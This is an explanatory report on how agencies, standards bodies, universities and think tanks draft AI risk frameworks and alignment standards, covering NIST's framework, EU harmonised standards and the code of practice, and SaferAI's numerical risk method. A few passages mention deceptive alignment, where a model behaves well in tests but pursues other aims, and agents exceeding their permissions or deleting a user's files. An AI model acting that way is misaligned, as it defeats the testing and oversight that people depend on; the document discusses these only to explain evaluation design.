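# How academics, think tanks and regulators jointly write AI risk frameworks and alignment standards

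## What the frameworks and standards are, and who takes part in writing them

AI risk frameworks and technical standards set out how organisations should build, test and oversee artificial intelligence. Public bodies commission or publish many of them but seldom write them alone. University researchers, think tanks, independent testing organisations and AI companies answer consultations, sit on committees and sometimes supply the first draft. A company can ignore some of these documents without consequence, but others determine in practice how it proves that it has obeyed the law.

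Part of this work concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Much more of it covers the routine work of running a technical organisation, such as keeping records, checking data and naming who is responsible for a decision.

Since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so in US government documents it does not mean the hypothetical, far-beyond-human systems that researchers call superintelligence.

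### Four kinds of document

An AI risk framework sets out how an organisation should find, measure, reduce and oversee the risks of its AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, wrote a well-known public example, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, through open consultation. Such a framework leaves most of the hard choices to the reader, including how much testing is enough. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also write their own frameworks, in which they set their own thresholds.

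A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods that a recognised standards body has approved under published rules. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters also separate normative clauses, which a company must meet to claim conformity, from informative ones, which are there to help.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Appointed experts wrote the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out commitments and, under each one, numbered measures for keeping it. Commitment 8, for instance, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Under Measure 8.1,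 the company allocates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, it provides staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold them, and under Measure 8.3, it promotes a healthy risk culture. These measures still left room for doubt, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on how to interpret Commitment 8, with a checklist for Measure 8.1.

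An agency guideline is a public body's statement of how to read a rule or carry out a task. In May 2026 the Commission opened a five-week consultation on draft guidelines about which AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) highlights one example from the draft, software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The software counts as a safety component even if the manufacturer sells it as an efficiency feature, because a failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Guidelines like these tell companies how the authority understands their existing duties, without creating new ones. Agencies without enforcement powers also publish guidelines, but those are only advice.

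Suppose each kind of document had to deal with the same demand, that a developer test a model before release. The wording might run roughly like this:

| Document | How it might put the demand | If a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | "Test the system before deployment for the risks you have identified, and record the results." | Nothing, unless a law, a contract or the company's own policy refers to the framework |
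| Technical standard | "The provider shall test each version before release by the method in Annex B and shall retain the results." | The company cannot claim conformity with the standard |
| Code of practice | "Signatories commit to assessing systemic risk before placing a model on the market. Measure 1: run evaluations for each risk." | The company breaks its commitment and has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duty |
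| Agency guideline | "The authority considers that a provider without pre-release test results has not met its duty to assess risk." | The authority will probably treat the company as in breach, though a court could disagree |

Of these four wordings, only the one in the standard specifies a method that would let two laboratories run the same test and compare results. Under the other three, the developer has to decide what counts as a test.

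### How a standard acquires legal weight

European law gives one class of standard an unusual status. A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It can bring what lawyers call a presumption of conformity, in three steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, specifying which legal requirements the standard should cover, and those bodies draft and approve a text.
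2. The Commission assesses the text against the law. If the assessment is positive, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
3. From then on, the law presumes that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

If an authority doubts the compliance of a company that follows the standard, the burden is on the authority to disprove it, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about AI standards. A company may comply by another route, but then it has to prove its compliance itself.

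So far, one standard has given companies that follow it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Until then, following the standard gave no presumption of conformity.

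The presumption is also narrow. It covers Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 concerns the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. A company that fully follows EN 18286 gains no presumption about its training data or human oversight. CEN and CENELEC were still developing the other European standards for the AI Act in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month. The duties the presumption covers do not bind anyone yet, since EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

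For general-purpose models, the Commission presents the code of practice as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. But the European Parliament briefing states that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models. So the most capable models, which are at the centre of most alignment research, come under the code, which has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

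### What an alignment standard would have to contain

People use "alignment standard" loosely for any standard or guideline on how to test, document or assure alignment. A standard that could settle whether a model is aligned would need a property, a test for it, a pass mark, and evidence that the test measures the property. Fire door standards have all four. The door has to hold back fire, a laboratory tests it in a furnace, it has to last a set number of minutes, and long experience shows how doors that pass behave in burning buildings.

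A standard for AI agents might require a model to stay within the permissions its operator has given it. Drafters would first have to define a violation, including whether it covers using access the operator left open by mistake. The test could consist of tasks that are easier to finish by exceeding the permissions. If the pass mark were fewer than one violation in 1,000 runs, a laboratory would need about 3,000 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the model met it. The result would only hold for tasks like the ones in the test.

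It is hard to get evidence that a model meets an alignment standard, because a capable model may be able to distinguish a test from real work. Researchers call the worst case deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests while pursuing something else, so a clean score is no evidence that it is aligned.

The closest thing to a method for handling this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and funds safety research, began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find serious gaps in this literature. They point out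 that one template bases the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports the claim. An alignment standard would need such an argument to justify its test.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on checks at the end of development, where the developer looks for problems and reports finding none. The safety case for an aircraft rests on design decisions made throughout its development as well as on successful test flights. They also reject a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case has to change as the system and its setting change. Standardising the duty to produce a safety case, while leaving its content open, could avoid this objection. That may well be worth doing, but it would yield a documentation standard with no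 pass mark for alignment.

Has any recognised body published an alignment standard in the full sense? Among the EU's harmonised standards there is none, and the Commission has not ordered one. Its request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
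- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Robustness and human oversight come closest to alignment, but a robust, supervised model could still pursue the wrong goal. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI. According to the European Commission, it does not fit the AI Act even as a management standard, which is why Europe needed EN 18286.

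In the US, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists six task groups in the consortium of outside organisations that NIST runs. One prepares "zero drafts" on testing and evaluation, which are first texts that NIST develops with outside contributors and then hands to a standards body. Another writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. The other four cover risk annotation, evaluation methods, the limitations of generative AI, and chemical and biological security. None of the groups has alignment as its subject, though some of their work, especially on evaluation methods, could one day contribute to an alignment standard. There is probably no alignment standard outside the EU either, but this is less certain than for the EU because ISO, IEC, IEEE and ETSI publish many AI documents, and one of them may come closer than those described here.

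### Who takes part

A regulator, in the strict sense, is a public body with legal power to require or forbid something. One example is the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can open investigations, compel companies to produce information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A regulator can give a text legal force and wants duties clear enough to enforce, but it tends to lack technical depth. The AI Office has brought in an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

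Many of the public partners in this field are not regulators. NIST measures things and publishes guidance, but it cannot order a developer to test a model. Neither can its centre for testing frontier models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a role in the US administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. That role does not give it the power to stop a release. UK AISI is in the same position.

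These bodies bring measurement skill and can bring competitors together, but they need companies' consent to get access to models. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for CAISI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported. CAISI had to ask for access that a regulator could have required. A government agency's aims also change with the government. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes how NIST removed "safety" from its consortium's name and shifted its work towards adoption and innovation.

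Standards bodies such as CEN, CENELEC and ISO are associations of national members, not regulators. They contribute procedure, through drafting rules, rounds of comment and formal votes. They want texts that their members can agree on and that industry will use. Some of those texts later acquire legal effect, so outsiders have an interest in how the committees reach them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman raised this issue with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

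University researchers bring methods and often have a view about which ones others are neglecting. Feakins and colleagues, for example, come from safety engineering at the University of York and want AI developers to use what that field has already learned. Think tanks usually bring draft text and a policy they want adopted. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, can provide test results that do not come from the company selling the model, but they first need access to the model, which generally only the developer can grant. Consumer groups also take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

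Developers have the models, the internal test results and the engineers who understand both. They want legal certainty and would prefer requirements close to what they already do. This makes every joint process difficult, because the companies with the best evidence about a risk would also bear the cost of a strict rule against it.

### Six questions to ask of any joint process

"Joint work" can mean anything from filling in a public comment form to voting on the final text. Six questions help distinguish these arrangements.

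1. Who commissions the work? Whoever does so largely sets the scope. The Commission left alignment out of its ten areas, so a harmonised standard on alignment is not on the way.
2. Who drafts? It is not always the body that asked for the text. Commission officials attend the meetings of JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, but they do not take part in the drafting.
3. Who may join, and at what cost? Experts apply to JTC 21 through their national standards body, whereas NIST admits organisations with relevant technical skills to its consortium first come, first served. Any fee is only part of the cost, since meetings eat up working time that a large company can spare more easily than a small charity can. StandICT, an EU-funded fellowship programme, has paid out over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each.
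4. What evidence do the participants see? Drafters without access to a developer's test results have to work from published research and from what the developer chooses to tell them.
5. How long does it take? The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and cited the first finished one in October 2026, nearly three and a half years later.
6. What force does the result have? It may be advice, a voluntary commitment, or a text that shifts the burden of proof in a dispute with a regulator. The answer can also change after the drafters have finished, if a legislature or a large customer decides to refer to a document that began as voluntary.

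## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, written through open consultation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a 48-page voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress ordered it, NIST staff wrote it, and anyone could comment on the drafts. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove some of its contents, which makes the framework a useful case for studying how well an agency's text withstands a change of government.

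### From the mandate to the published text

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary resource to help organisations manage AI risks. NIST lists other duties under the same Act, including reaching out to interested parties and supporting guidelines for detecting bias in training data.

NIST began with a request for information, a set of questions that a public body publishes before drafting and that anyone may answer in writing. It asked what made AI risks hard to manage, how respondents defined and measured trustworthiness, which existing standards it should consider and how it should structure the framework. Answers were due on 19 August 2021, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). Respondents had three weeks from the request's publication, which is not long for a university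 or charity that first has to agree internally on what to say. The two later drafts each had a comment period of about six weeks.

The main steps, most of them from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), were these:

| Date | What NIST issued | How outsiders could respond |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | Written answers, then a workshop on 19–21 October |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | Written comments |
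| 17 March 2022 | First draft | Workshop on 29–31 March, written comments until 29 April |
| August 2022 | Second draft, with a draft Playbook of suggested actions | Written comments until 29 September, workshop on 18–19 October |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 | Comments on the Playbook until 27 February |

NIST spent the third day of the March workshop on harmful bias, the subject of a separate report it had just published. After the October workshop, it had a little over three months to turn the second draft into the final text. At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the agency had heard from more than 240 organisations in industry, academia, civil society and government, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The figure shows that the consultation was broad, but not how many organisations came from each sector.

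NIST kept control of the text throughout. Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of its Information Technology Laboratory, coordinated the work, and NIST cites the framework as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The White House was also closely involved. Alondra Nelson of its Office of Science and Technology Policy said at the launch that her office and NIST had been "linking arms", and she called NIST's work a cornerstone of the Biden administration's thinking on technology. The Republican chairman of the House science committee and its senior Democrat both praised the framework, so it started with support from both parties.

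### What commenters could decide

Commenters could propose definitions, point out risks that NIST had missed or object to a passage, but they had no vote, and NIST staff decided how to respond. The agency calls the process "consensus-driven", but NIST alone judged whether there was enough agreement to publish. In a standards committee, members can vote against a text they dislike.

Much of the design was also in place before the first comment arrived. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, so anyone who wrote in for binding limits would have been asking for something other than what Congress had ordered. In the request for information, NIST already described a flexible, risk-based framework that focused on outcomes and would be updated as a "living document". Tabassi told Nextgov at the time that it should give developers, users and evaluators a common language while letting them adapt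 the terms. The published version closely fits these descriptions.

Open consultation has advantages over a committee. There is no membership fee and nobody needs a nomination, so a single academic can send in a letter alongside Google's. NIST posts the comments it receives on the request for information and the drafts, so a university can read what a company has asked for and answer it in the next round. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page on how to take part, adds that the agency also approached companies, academics, consumer groups and others directly. There were also many small group meetings outside the written rounds, and the posted letters don't show who said what in them.

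NIST reports that it "considered all suggestions", which is a weaker commitment than explaining what became of each. The final framework describes the consultation in a paragraph and doesn't attribute any clause to a commenter, so readers can't tell from it how much any one letter changed.

The framework's strongest clause shows how hard it is to trace influence. If a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because it is already doing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe, NIST wants the organisation to stop developing and deploying it, "in a safe manner", until those risks are sufficiently under control. To show that this clause came from its proposal, a university centre would need a letter requesting it, an earlier draft without it and a later draft with it. Even then, other commenters might have asked for the same thing, or NIST staff might have planned it anyway. A published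 table of comments and replies would settle many such questions. Without one, NIST's general statement that the responses helped shape the framework is credible, but it does not prove that NIST adopted any particular university's or think tank's proposal.

### The four functions, with one worked risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should work accurately and dependably, avoid endangering people, and withstand attacks and failures. The people responsible for the system should be open about it and accountable for it, and users should be able to understand how it works and what its output means. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly. These characteristics can conflict. For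 example, protecting privacy may make a system less accurate when there is little data.

The practical part of the framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having documented a risk, but does not specify how to achieve it.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, so that nurses can read the urgent ones first. One risk is that the software marks a message about chest pain as routine and nobody reads it until the next day.

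Govern concerns the whole organisation and applies throughout. The hospital's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the hospital writes down who does what and trains those people. It also needs a way to decide how much risk management a system requires, given the hospital's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

To map the risk, the hospital describes what the software is for, who will use it and where it could fail. It consults people outside the project team, including patients. These people might point out that someone writing in a second language may not describe chest pain in the words the software has learned to recognise. The hospital then estimates how likely a missed message is and how much harm it would do. It can then make a first decision on whether to continue.

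Next the hospital has to measure. It runs the software on old messages, including 100 that nurses had judged urgent, and the software misses four of those. Three are among the 20 messages from patients writing in a second language, and one is among the other 80. The miss rate is therefore 4% overall, but 15% for patients writing in a second language and about 1% for everyone else. With 50 urgent messages a month, the hospital should expect the software to miss about two. It should also record what it could not measure, such as whether nurses will stop checking the routine pile once they trust the software.

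Under the manage function, the hospital decides whether to proceed and how to respond to the risk, which NIST says can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The hospital might let the software reorder the queue but still have a nurse read every message the same day. It should also consider alternatives without AI, such as a form that asks patients directly whether they have chest pain, which might work better. If it goes ahead, it gives someone the authority to switch the software off, watches for missed messages and tells the people affected about errors.

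Organisations do not have to perform the functions in this order, and NIST expects them to go back and forth. For example, they may need to return to the map stage if a problem emerges after launch.

Very little of the framework directly concerns alignment. The closest provision is a subcategory of the Manage function about shutting down systems that perform in ways "inconsistent with intended use". It would apply to an AI agent that deletes files its user wanted to keep, but NIST doesn't specify a test that could show before release whether an agent is likely to do this.

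### Why the framework sets no thresholds

The hospital now knows its miss rates, but NIST does not set an acceptable rate. The agency says explicitly that it does not prescribe risk tolerance, mainly because the right level depends on the use. A 4% error rate would be trivial in software that recommends films but could be fatal in a hospital. Tolerance also depends on the law and an organisation's priorities, and it changes as systems and norms change.

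A second difficulty is that, as NIST acknowledges, there is no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses. Laboratory results may not hold in real use, and organisations can game their metrics. A threshold based on a poor metric would give false reassurance. NIST therefore refers organisations first to existing laws and sector guidelines, and where there are none, it tells them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings while questions about tolerance remain unresolved.

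This leads to the criticism that the framework is too general to check, and the text offers plenty of support for it. One subcategory calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed their risk tolerance, but they set that tolerance themselves. A hospital that accepted a 15% miss rate could meet this test as well as one that insisted on 1%. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may select only some of the categories. So when a company announces that it follows the framework, an outsider learns little about what it has done. Even under the clause about stopping, the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable and when it has managed them sufficiently.

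Despite this criticism, an auditor could still check some things. The auditor could ask the hospital for its written tolerance, its test results and the name of the person who can switch the software off. If the hospital had set a limit of 2% and launched at 4%, it would clearly have failed by its own standard. But the auditor could not use the framework to show that the limit itself was too lax, which is the more important question for the most dangerous systems.

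NIST favours flexibility partly because the framework is for organisations of every size and in every sector, and a rule precise enough for a hospital would be useless to a bank. AI also changes fast, so a detailed text would soon be out of date. In 2021 Tabassi argued that involving people in a voluntary project could lead more of them to adopt the result. NIST has since described the framework as "exceptionally well-received" and reported that public and private bodies in the US and abroad are adopting it or building it into their own practices. This is the agency's account of its own work, and a document is easier to adopt when organisations can choose which parts to follow. When NIST published the framework, it left evaluating its effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work with the AI community.

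The better argument for NIST is that it had few other options, because Congress asked for a voluntary resource and NIST cannot enforce limits. Even a precise threshold would have been only advice, and companies that disliked it could have dropped the whole framework.

NIST extended its work on testing in August 2026 with a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The method should help an organisation that does not know where to begin, but it is unlikely to answer the critics, because results are hard to compare when companies design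 their own tests.

### Extending the framework through profiles

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, which are versions adapted to a particular sector, technology or use, such as hiring. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to, then compare the two to find the gaps. NIST (2025) encourages outsiders to write profiles too. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one for general-purpose AI.

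The best-known profile from NIST itself covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It helps organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and suggests actions for managing them. The profile originated in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. NIST had released four draft publications by the end of April 2024, 180 days after the order, according to National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024). It issued the final Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, nine months after the order, which was half the time it had spent on the framework.

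President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place. NIST still presented it on the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, in June 2026. The agency has also continued to write new profiles under the Trump administration. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, NIST IR 8596, which combines the AI framework with NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each cybersecurity outcome, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. This gives organisations more direction than the AI framework itself does. NIST allowed 45 days for comments. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

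The State Department wrote another profile, on AI and human rights, as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society. NIST (2025) promoted it on the framework's home page in January of that year, but by June 2026 the page no longer mentioned it. NIST gave no reason on the page, and the change may have been routine.

### The instruction of 2025 and the unfinished revision

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. In a notice above the online text of the framework, NIST reports that the plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

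Of the three topics, the 2023 text clearly refers only to diversity. The third category under the Govern function prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risk, and its first subcategory calls for a diverse team to inform decisions. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in either of the text's two main parts. One subcategory covers the environmental impact of training and running models, and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

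Removing that category would also affect its other subcategory, which is about defining who does what when people and AI systems work together, and who oversees the systems. That subcategory has much more to do with safety than with demographics, so NIST would have to move it or rewrite the heading above it. NIST also has a practical reason for recommending diverse teams, since people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice each other's assumptions and spot problems, as the patients did in the hospital example. NIST could keep the advice to consult widely and drop the demographic language, but an organisation that followed the new wording might consult a narrower group.

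By October 2026, more than 14 months after the Action Plan, NIST had not published the revised framework. It said in its notices that a revision was in progress, but gave no date and announced no draft for comment. The framework's name may also change. Within a day of the September order on "super intelligence", NIST had retitled its main page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still used the framework's old name.

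The law protects the existence of an agency's framework better than its wording. A president cannot repeal the 2020 Act, and an order against diversity language does not cancel NIST's duty to support guidelines on bias in training data, because Congress imposed that duty. But NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and the White House can direct what its staff write. The 240 organisations consulted could advise on the text but not control it. Neither their comments nor praise from both parties in Congress prevented the White House from ordering changes two and a half years later.

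In 2021 NIST asked the public what the framework should contain before writing it, but in 2025 the White House decided on three deletions before any public consultation on the revision. NIST could still publish a draft and invite comments, as it has kept doing for other documents, including the cybersecurity profile and the TEVV-Athlon draft. It also promised in the 2023 framework to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. But if the deletions are already fixed, comments on them can only affect how NIST carries them out.

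Politics had influenced the document before this, since NIST had worked closely with the Biden White House. But the earlier influence, unlike this, came during an open process in which anyone could object to a draft before it was final.

The practical effect may be small for organisations that already use the framework, because they don't have to follow the 2023 version or replace it with the new one. A hospital that has built its procedures around the 2023 version can keep them, including the diverse team, unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires the latest edition.

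## Frameworks drafted by universities and think tanks

NIST leaves readers to set the hardest numbers in its framework and encourages outsiders to write more specific versions. Some universities and think tanks have done that, and others have written whole frameworks of their own. They can be stricter than an agency because they need no legal mandate or political approval to publish. But their texts have no official standing, and it is often unclear who paid for them. Three examples come from the University of California, Berkeley; the French non-profit SaferAI; and the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, working with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

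### The three teams

The Berkeley text, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett et al., 2025), is the oldest of the three, first published in November 2023. It adapts NIST's framework and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894 to general-purpose models, mainly for developers of the largest ones. Version 1.1, the first annual update, has eight authors, most of them from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The profile is a university publication, not a technical standard in the strict sense, although both titles use the word "standards".

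The Berkeley team wants more than voluntary guidance. Its Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, called for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, a duty on developers to follow them, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce that duty. The profile is therefore also a sample of the rules the team hopes will become binding. The team's members are affiliated with parts of a public university, but outside grants fund much university research, so these affiliations don't show who paid for the project.

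SaferAI's framework, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a response to weaknesses in the frameworks that companies were writing for themselves. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen developers had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, following the example of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper says that the existing company frameworks generally ignored the literature on risk management and set no well-defined limit on acceptable risk. One of its six authors, Fabien Roger, worked on it while at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The acknowledgements thank ten people for comments, among them Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley team, and the paper names no funder.

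SaferAI has regular contact with official bodies. It worked with the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Standards Hub to write *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international standards. Two people who co-wrote the framework also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), alongside staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the British Standards Institution. Think-tank staff also sit on European standards committees.

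SaferAI also advises companies, which creates a conflict of interest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' frameworks against SaferAI's method and discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies that made the promise in Seoul. Readers can allow for this, but it is still awkward for an adviser to grade its client's work by its own method.

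Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed non-profit, and Concordia AI published their framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The latest edition, Framework 2.0, dates from July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) then added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five of its eight authors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models. They name no funder, and they thank six reviewers and the participants in two workshops, in Paris and Shanghai. One reviewer, Gabriel Wagner, writes for Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, so the review was not wholly external.

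### SaferAI's method, with numbers

NIST tells an organisation to decide how much risk it can bear. Campos and colleagues want a frontier developer to state that risk tolerance as a number, preferably a probability of a given amount of harm per year. The developer then translates it into two measurable thresholds. A key risk indicator shows when the model has become more dangerous, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The two form an if-then rule: if the model reaches the warning level, the safeguards must reach the required level. If they can't, the developer must pause development until they can.

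In a short fictional example from the paper, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The security levels come from a RAND report on protecting a model's weights from theft. Campos and colleagues don't show how the three figures are related, but a simplified calculation can.

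Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model for a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. Its warning level is a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark. Experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would seriously try to use a model of that ability for such an attack, and that each group with unrestricted use of it would have a 2% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

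1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%.

That is far above the tolerance. Now suppose account checks and filters keep out all but one group in 40. Each group's chance of success falls from 2% to 0.05%, and the yearly risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1%.

The rule is therefore that once the model scores 60%, the safeguards must stop at least 39 groups out of 40.

Any two of the three settings determine the third. If the best safeguards available stop only nine groups in ten, a developer that keeps the 1% tolerance cannot keep the 60% model. It would have to limit the model's capability so that a group with unrestricted use has a 0.5% chance of success. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks and can more easily change how capable the model is.

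The numbers in the example are not equally solid:

| Number | Value in the example | What a developer could base it on today |
|---|---|---|
| The model's benchmark score | 60% | Measurement, though a half-hearted test will understate what the model can do |
| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | 1 in 40 | Partly measurement: hired testers can try to get past them, but they are not real criminals |
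| Groups that try each year | 20 | A rough estimate from crime records and signs of misuse |
| Chance that a group with unrestricted use succeeds | 2% | Expert judgement |
| Risk tolerance | 1% per year, $500 million | A value judgement that no test can supply |

The calculation depends heavily on the 2%. If the true figure were 10%, the same safeguards would leave a yearly risk of about 5%, five times the tolerance, and no one could detect the error from the benchmark score or the tests of the safeguards. SaferAI suggests making such estimates with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. They might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise by 10 percentage points the odds that a criminal group gets malware into a large American company. The survey makes the experts' judgement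 explicit, but they have little experience of such attacks to go on. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance.

SaferAI would rather have regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No AI developer had stated a tolerance in this form when SaferAI published its paper. Until a regulator acts, SaferAI wants developers to set their own tolerances after consulting the public. This only partly fixes the weakness that critics see in NIST's framework, since a reckless company could choose 10% and still comply. But the company would have to publish and defend that figure, which is harder than saying it manages risk responsibly.

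The method is weakest on alignment. The example assumes that the danger comes from criminals and that the model does nothing harmful unless asked. Campos and colleagues recognise that once a model can cause serious harm, a developer needs positive evidence that it won't. They call the methods for producing such evidence "assurance processes" and note that, in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for large language models. One indicator they suggest is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. They don't propose a pass mark for it, and any pass mark would be hard to justify at present.

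### When anyone can download the model

The Shanghai framework sets red and yellow lines instead of a numerical tolerance. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. For models past a yellow line, Framework 2.0 relies on user identity checks, input and output filters, and oversight of where the model runs. Tse and colleagues point out that all three require the developer to control access, which it gives up when it releases the weights.

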